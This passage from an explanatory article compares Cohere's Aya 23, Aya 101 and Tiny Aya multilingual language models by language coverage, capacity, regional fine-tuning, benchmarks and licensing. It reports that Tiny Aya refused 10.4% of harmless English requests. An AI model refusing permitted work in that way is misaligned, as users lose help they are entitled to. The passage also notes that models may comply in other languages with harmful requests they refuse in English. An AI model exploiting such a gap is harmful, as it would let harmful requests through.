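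The same numbers can be used to estimate what Aya 23 gained from covering fewer languages. A model with 23 languages needs about 70% as many parameters as one with 101, so a model of roughly 9 billion parameters should have as much capacity for each language as Aya 101 had with 13 billion. Aya 23 8B is slightly smaller than that. On this estimate, its smaller size offset all the capacity it gained by covering fewer languages, and its improvement over Aya 101 must come from something other than capacity. The 35B model does have more capacity for each language, but mostly because it is much larger than Aya 101.

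This is only a rough estimate, partly because mT5 has a different architecture. Covering fewer languages can also help by leaving more training text for each one. With a fixed amount of training, each of 23 languages gets on average 4.4 times as much text as each of 101. That may have mattered more for Aya 23 than capacity did, but Cohere has not published how much text it used to train the Command models.

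### Why the experiments disagree

The results of Foroutan and colleagues and of Longpre and colleagues agree more than their conclusions suggest. Longpre and colleagues gave every language the same share, so each new one took as much training as English or Chinese. Under Foroutan and colleagues' natural distribution, a new language took almost no training. With temperature sampling, which lies between the two, Foroutan and colleagues also found that loss rose.

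The two studies also used different baselines. Longpre and colleagues compared their multilingual models with models trained on a single language, while Foroutan and colleagues' smallest mixture already had 25 languages besides English. According to the formula, most of the damage comes from the first languages added. Going from one language to 25 raises the capacity term by 42%, but going from 25 to 100 raises it by only another 16%.

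*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* shows how much such choices matter. The researchers trained small models on up to 100 languages and compared eight setups. The setups differed in whether the total amount of training was fixed or grew with the number of languages, whether languages were sampled evenly or realistically, and whether results were averaged over all languages or over the same ten. The researchers measured how well each model grouped texts by meaning, within and across languages. Quality fell consistently as languages were added in four of the setups. In the other four, the tested languages generally kept plenty of training text.

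It is hard to say which of these conditions is closest to Aya 23, because Cohere has not disclosed how it divided the Command models' pre-training text among languages. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, describe that text as balanced, but Aryabumi and colleagues describe only the sample they used to train the tokenizer as balanced.

The choice of languages matters too. Longpre and colleagues trained models on pairs of languages and scored how much each language helped or hurt the other, where zero means no effect. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Thirteen of Aya 23's languages use the Latin script, and the other ten use eight other scripts. A model limited to 23 Latin-script languages might have avoided more interference, but it would have been much less useful.

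### Evidence from 2026

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* reports a much steeper decline on its spelling task, in a model more than 5,000 times smaller than Aya 23 8B. The score is the share of the possible improvement the model achieves, after subtracting the errors it introduces. Averaged over ten languages, the score fell 40%, from 0.316 when the model learned two languages to 0.191 when it learned twelve.

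When the experiment capped the total amount of training data, the drop was 52%. The paper concludes that a shortage of data does not explain the decline. But under the cap, adding languages leaves less data for each, so we would expect a data shortage to cause a steeper drop. The uncapped runs are better evidence of competition between languages, because each language kept all its data and still got worse. But those runs stopped after at most 8,000 steps, enough for about seven passes through the data for twelve languages and nearly sixty through the English data alone, so some of the decline may come from too little training.

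Spanish and Italian, which the ten-language average leaves out, improved when the model was trained on more languages together. They had the fewest examples of words that needed correcting, and even at its best the model introduced more errors than it fixed in both. So competition between languages can be severe in a tiny model trained from scratch, while languages with very little data still gain from sharing. Neither result shows how strong the competition is in a model with 8 billion parameters and extensive pre-training.

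*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* proves a narrower result about how long a model's vectors must be to keep many languages apart while still placing translations close together. The proof builds each vector from two parts, one for the meaning and one for the language. The meaning part is the same in every language, so only the language part needs to grow as languages are added. It can grow slowly because the number of clearly separated directions in a space rises exponentially with the number of dimensions. Thirty extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, and Aya 23 8B's vectors have 4,096.

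It is therefore unlikely that Aya 101 struggled because its vectors had no room to keep 101 languages apart. But the proof assumes all languages share one set of concepts, and does not show that training would find such an efficient arrangement. A chatbot also has to learn each language's words and grammar well enough to write in it, and the proof puts no limit on how much capacity that takes.

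## The languages left out and the limits of the licence

Aya 101 covers all of Aya 23's languages and 78 others, many of them widely spoken. Bengali and Urdu each have more than 200 million speakers, including second-language speakers. Marathi, Telugu and Tamil have roughly 80 to 100 million each, Hausa and Swahili at least 80 million, Javanese about 70 million, Thai and Amharic about 60 million, and Yoruba more than 40 million. Czech, Greek and Hebrew, which Aya 23 does cover, have around ten million each. The lab took Aya 23's list from Command R's pre-training data, and the result favours Europe, with 13 European languages, only Hindi from South Asia, and none native to sub-Saharan Africa.

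Aryabumi and colleagues estimate that the 23 languages reach about half of the world's population, but they acknowledge that the pre-training data underrepresents the languages of Asia and Africa. Both can be true because a few languages, such as English, Chinese, Hindi and Spanish, account for most of the speakers. Aryabumi and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at the estimate. If it includes second-language speakers, it counts a Nigerian who speaks Hausa at home and English at work, even if she would rather ask the model questions in Hausa.

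The cut also left most of the Aya volunteers' work unused. They had produced 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, but only 55,000 (27%) are in Aya 23's languages. Of the human-written pairs used to train Aya 101, 56% were in languages that Üstün and colleagues class as lower-resourced, none of which Aya 23 covers.

Aryabumi and colleagues present much of the case for breadth in their introduction. Models can do far worse in languages absent from their pre-training, and people who write in languages other than English often pay more and wait longer for answers. Gaps in coverage also create security flaws for everyone, since a model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in another language. Languages are hard to add after pre-training, so a model built on Command R tends to have the same gaps.

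The averages for two tests hint at how Aya 23 does in the dropped languages. On XCOPA, the 8B model and Aya 101 were level, so if the 8B model did clearly better in the five languages that Aya 23 covers, it must have done worse in the other six. On XStoryCloze, which tests story endings, the 8B model led by 1.9 points, although Aya 23 does not cover four of the ten languages (Basque, Burmese, Swahili and Telugu). Neither model scored far above chance on either test.

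Speakers of the dropped languages could keep using Aya 101, with its outdated knowledge and weak maths.

### The return to breadth

In February 2026 the lab, by then called Cohere Labs, released Tiny Aya, a family of open-weight models with 3.35 billion parameters each. Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Aya*, describe it as covering 70 languages. The list in the documentation page Cohere's *Tiny Aya* has only 67 names, which fall into five regions:

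| Region, as the lab defines it | Aya 23 | Tiny Aya |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 13 | 31 |
| West Asia | 4 | 5 |
| South Asia | 1 | 9 |
| Asia-Pacific | 5 | 12 |
| Africa | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 67 |

Tiny Aya covers all of Aya 23's languages and 42 of the 78 Aya 101 languages that Aya 23 dropped. The other 36 are still missing, including Afrikaans, Kazakh, Nyanja and Sinhala. Tiny Aya also adds Croatian and Wolof, a West African language. Volunteers had written Wolof examples for the Aya project years earlier, but the lab couldn't use them for Aya 101 because mT5 did not cover the language.

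Tiny Aya has about 0.05 billion parameters per language, less than half of Aya 101's 0.13 billion. If capacity had been Aya 101's main problem, Tiny Aya would probably do worse. Yet it solves 52.8% of grade-school maths problems across 35 languages, while Aya 101 solved 8.1% across seven. The prompts and test sets differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Tiny Aya was also pre-trained on 6 trillion tokens, about six times as many as mT5, and its fine-tuning data includes answers generated with help from much larger models.

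Its developers also tried to divide the vocabulary more fairly among languages. They trained a tokenizer with 262,000 tokens on text weighted by how much was available in each language and by the language's family and script. This gives languages with little text more influence than their share of the web would.

### Regional models

The lab's main new idea for easing the trade-off is to specialise after pre-training. All the Tiny Aya models start from one base model, which learned all 70 languages together. The lab then fine-tuned a global model on data from every region and three other models on narrower mixtures:

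- Water: European, West Asian and Asia-Pacific languages
- Earth: European, West Asian and African languages
- Fire: South Asian languages

Every mixture also includes English and computer code. A Tamil speaker can use Fire, whose fine-tuning did not also have to cover languages such as Finnish. Cohere argued at the launch that this specialisation gives each model a stronger grounding in its languages and cultures, according to BetaKit's *From Amharic to Zulu* (2026).

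Narrow fine-tuning can make a model less safe and worse at following instructions in general. The lab therefore merged each regional model with the global one, which means combining their parameters numerically without any more training. In the simplest version, each parameter becomes a weighted average:

merged = (1 − λ) × global + λ × regional

A λ of 0 gives the global model and a λ of 1 gives the regional one. Salamanca and colleagues tried several values of λ and two other, more elaborate merging methods, then chose the best result for each region, considering its weakest languages as well as the average.

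Specialisation helped most with translation from English, where it raised ChrF scores by an average of 5.5 points for South Asian languages and 1.7 for African ones. ChrF measures, out of 100, how closely the characters of a translation match a reference text. On other tasks, the regional models generally performed much like the global one. Specialisation reduces competition between languages only during fine-tuning, and the base model still has to fit 70 languages into 3.35 billion parameters.

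### How good is Tiny Aya?

Salamanca and colleagues compared the global model with models of similar size from Google (Gemma 3) and Alibaba (Qwen3 and Qwen3.5):

| Test | Tiny Aya Global | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from English, 66 languages (ChrF) | 43.5 | 38.9 | 30.5 | 36.1 |
| Open-ended answers, 66 languages (out of 100) | 86.9 | 77.6 | 67.3 | 81.1 |
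| Maths, 35 languages (% correct) | 52.8 | 55.4 | 60.9 | 62.5 |
| Maths, African languages only (% correct) | 39.2 | 17.6 | 6.3 | 20.9 |
| Knowledge, 42 languages (% correct) | 44.9 | 45.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 |

Tiny Aya is the best of the four at translation and open-ended writing, but it is the worst at knowledge and has the lowest average maths score. Its main strength is that its performance varies less across languages. On the open-ended prompts, its scores had a standard deviation of 6.2 points, compared with 24.9 for Gemma 3. On maths in African languages, it scored nearly twice as high as the next-best model. However, the 66 languages are the ones Tiny Aya was built for, and the other models may not support all of them. Google doesn't list the 140 or so languages that Gemma 3 covers.

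OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the open-ended answers for accuracy, fluency, coherence and how well they followed the instructions. The lab had judged Aya 23 by win rates, but dropped them when evaluating Tiny Aya because they can mislead. In early tests, Tiny Aya won more than 90% of comparisons with Gemma 3 in Welsh simply because it could write Welsh, regardless of how good its answers were. Aya 23's win rates against Mistral 7B may have the same flaw, since Mistral 7B often answered in English when it summarised articles in other languages.

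Language coverage also affects safety. Salamanca and colleagues found that their models were safest when the fine-tuning data included examples in the language of the request. Tiny Aya responded safely to 94% of harmful prompts in Swahili, while Qwen3 4B gave invalid responses to 91% and unsafe ones to 7%. In English, Tiny Aya refused 10.4% of harmless requests, compared with 4.0% for Qwen3 4B. Merging made the regional models safer, but one of them, Earth, responded safely only 77.5% of the time in its weakest language, compared with 87.0% for the global model.

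Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, concluded that Tiny Aya's base model is heavily skewed towards high-resource languages, and that it does worse than other models of up to 9 billion parameters in low- and mid-resource ones. They tested grammar in 101 languages with about 121,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "the system acts" and "the system act". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Tiny Aya's base model scored 97.6% in the seven languages with the most web text, 74.1% in mid-resource languages and 62.1% in the lowest-resource group.

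The finding is less damaging than it sounds, because Tiny Aya supports only five of the 56 languages in the two lower groups: Amharic, Gujarati, Irish, Welsh and Wolof. The other 51 include Gothic and Hittite, which nobody has spoken natively for centuries. In Welsh, the Tiny Aya base model scored 85.1%, ahead of the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (both 79.5%).

The Hindi result is more worrying. Tiny Aya supports Hindi but scored only 67.0%, while the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 96.4%. The test has 1,447 Hindi pairs, so chance can't explain the gap, although a technical problem might. Tiny Aya also trailed the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in Marathi, scoring 74.1% against 85.9%. These tests cover only agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, and don't measure how well a model writes or translates.

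Alibaba's Qwen3 is nominally a much broader model. Its pre-training covered 119 languages and 36 trillion tokens, six times as many tokens as Tiny Aya's, and its successor Qwen3.5 supports 201 languages and dialects. But Salamanca and colleagues note that Qwen3's developers evaluated it in only 65 languages. It also scored just 6.3% on maths in African languages, which shows that covering many languages doesn't guarantee good performance in them. Qwen3 does better than Tiny Aya on the knowledge test and maths overall, so the choice between them depends a lot on the language and the task.

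### What the licence allows

Aya 23 also has a more restrictive licence than Aya 101. The lab released Aya 101 under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the required notices. Aya 23's CC-BY-NC licence requires credit and forbids commercial use. Cohere also requires users to follow an acceptable use policy and to share their contact details before downloading the weights. Submitting these details signs them up for emails about Cohere's research, events and products, though they can unsubscribe.

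A university researcher can do most things with Aya 23, including running it, fine-tuning it, inspecting its parameters and sharing a modified version for non-commercial purposes. A company can't sell a product built on the weights. It may be able to use them for non-commercial research, because the restriction applies to the use and not to the type of organisation, but it is unclear whether research meant to lead to a product qualifies. A public body could probably run a free information service on Aya 23. If it charged fees or hired a company to run the service for profit, it would need legal advice or Cohere's permission.

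This is why Aya 23 has open weights but is not open source. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which is the usual one, a licence can't exclude any field of use, and the definition gives business as an example. The organisation's 2024 definition of open-source AI also requires detailed information about the training data, which Cohere hasn't published. People often confuse the two terms. Trinley and colleagues, for instance, call Aya 23 8B open-source.

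Cohere gives no reason in the launch post, the model card or the technical report for the non-commercial terms. The choice seems odd because the lab favoured fine-tuning datasets whose creators allow commercial use.

### The Command R+ exception

Cohere's terms of use forbid customers from training models on the output of its models. Aryabumi and colleagues needed a special exception to train Aya 23 on 1.63 million answers from Command R+. Many of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The lab kept the users' prompts but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Command R+.

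The exception applied to the Aya releases, so other labs can't copy the method freely. A university in Vietnam would need Cohere's permission to generate Vietnamese training data with Command R+, even for a non-commercial model. It could generate the answers with a different model, but then it wouldn't be reproducing Aya 23. The restriction affects one of the main improvements over Aya 101's fine-tuning data, the use of directly generated answers.

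### Who gains and who loses

Cohere offered the weights for "fundamental research and safety auditing", and they are useful for both. The company sells access to the Command models and could have offered Aya 23 only as a paid service. Researchers would then have seen the model's answers but not its internal workings.

Access to Aya 23's weights let Trinley and colleagues study which languages the model draws on before it produces an answer, something people outside Cohere could not have learned from its answers alone. They used the logit lens, a method that converts a model's intermediate calculations into words. When Aya 23 8B translated from English to Chinese, they found traces of several languages, including Japanese, in its middle and later layers. English was still the strongest, but Meta's Llama 3.1 relied on it much more.

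The licence restricts companies that want to build products in the languages Aya 23 covers. A Ukrainian or Vietnamese start-up can test the model but can't sell a service that runs on the weights. It could legally use Aya 101, which is much weaker, or Qwen3, which Alibaba released under Apache 2.0.

The restriction matters more for Tiny Aya, because the model covers languages with fewer good alternatives. Cohere Labs' model cards for *tiny-aya-global* and *tiny-aya-en-thinker* give the same CC-BY-NC licence and require users to follow the acceptable use policy. Cohere Labs directs prospective commercial users of the en-thinker model to Cohere's sales team. Developers can also reach Tiny Aya through Cohere's online service, but they then lose the ability to run it offline, which is one of its main advantages. Salamanca and colleagues compressed the model to 2.14 gigabytes and ran it on an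 iPhone 17 Pro at about 32 tokens per second. A company that wanted to sell an offline health app in Amharic or Khmer would need the weights, and therefore a commercial agreement with Cohere.
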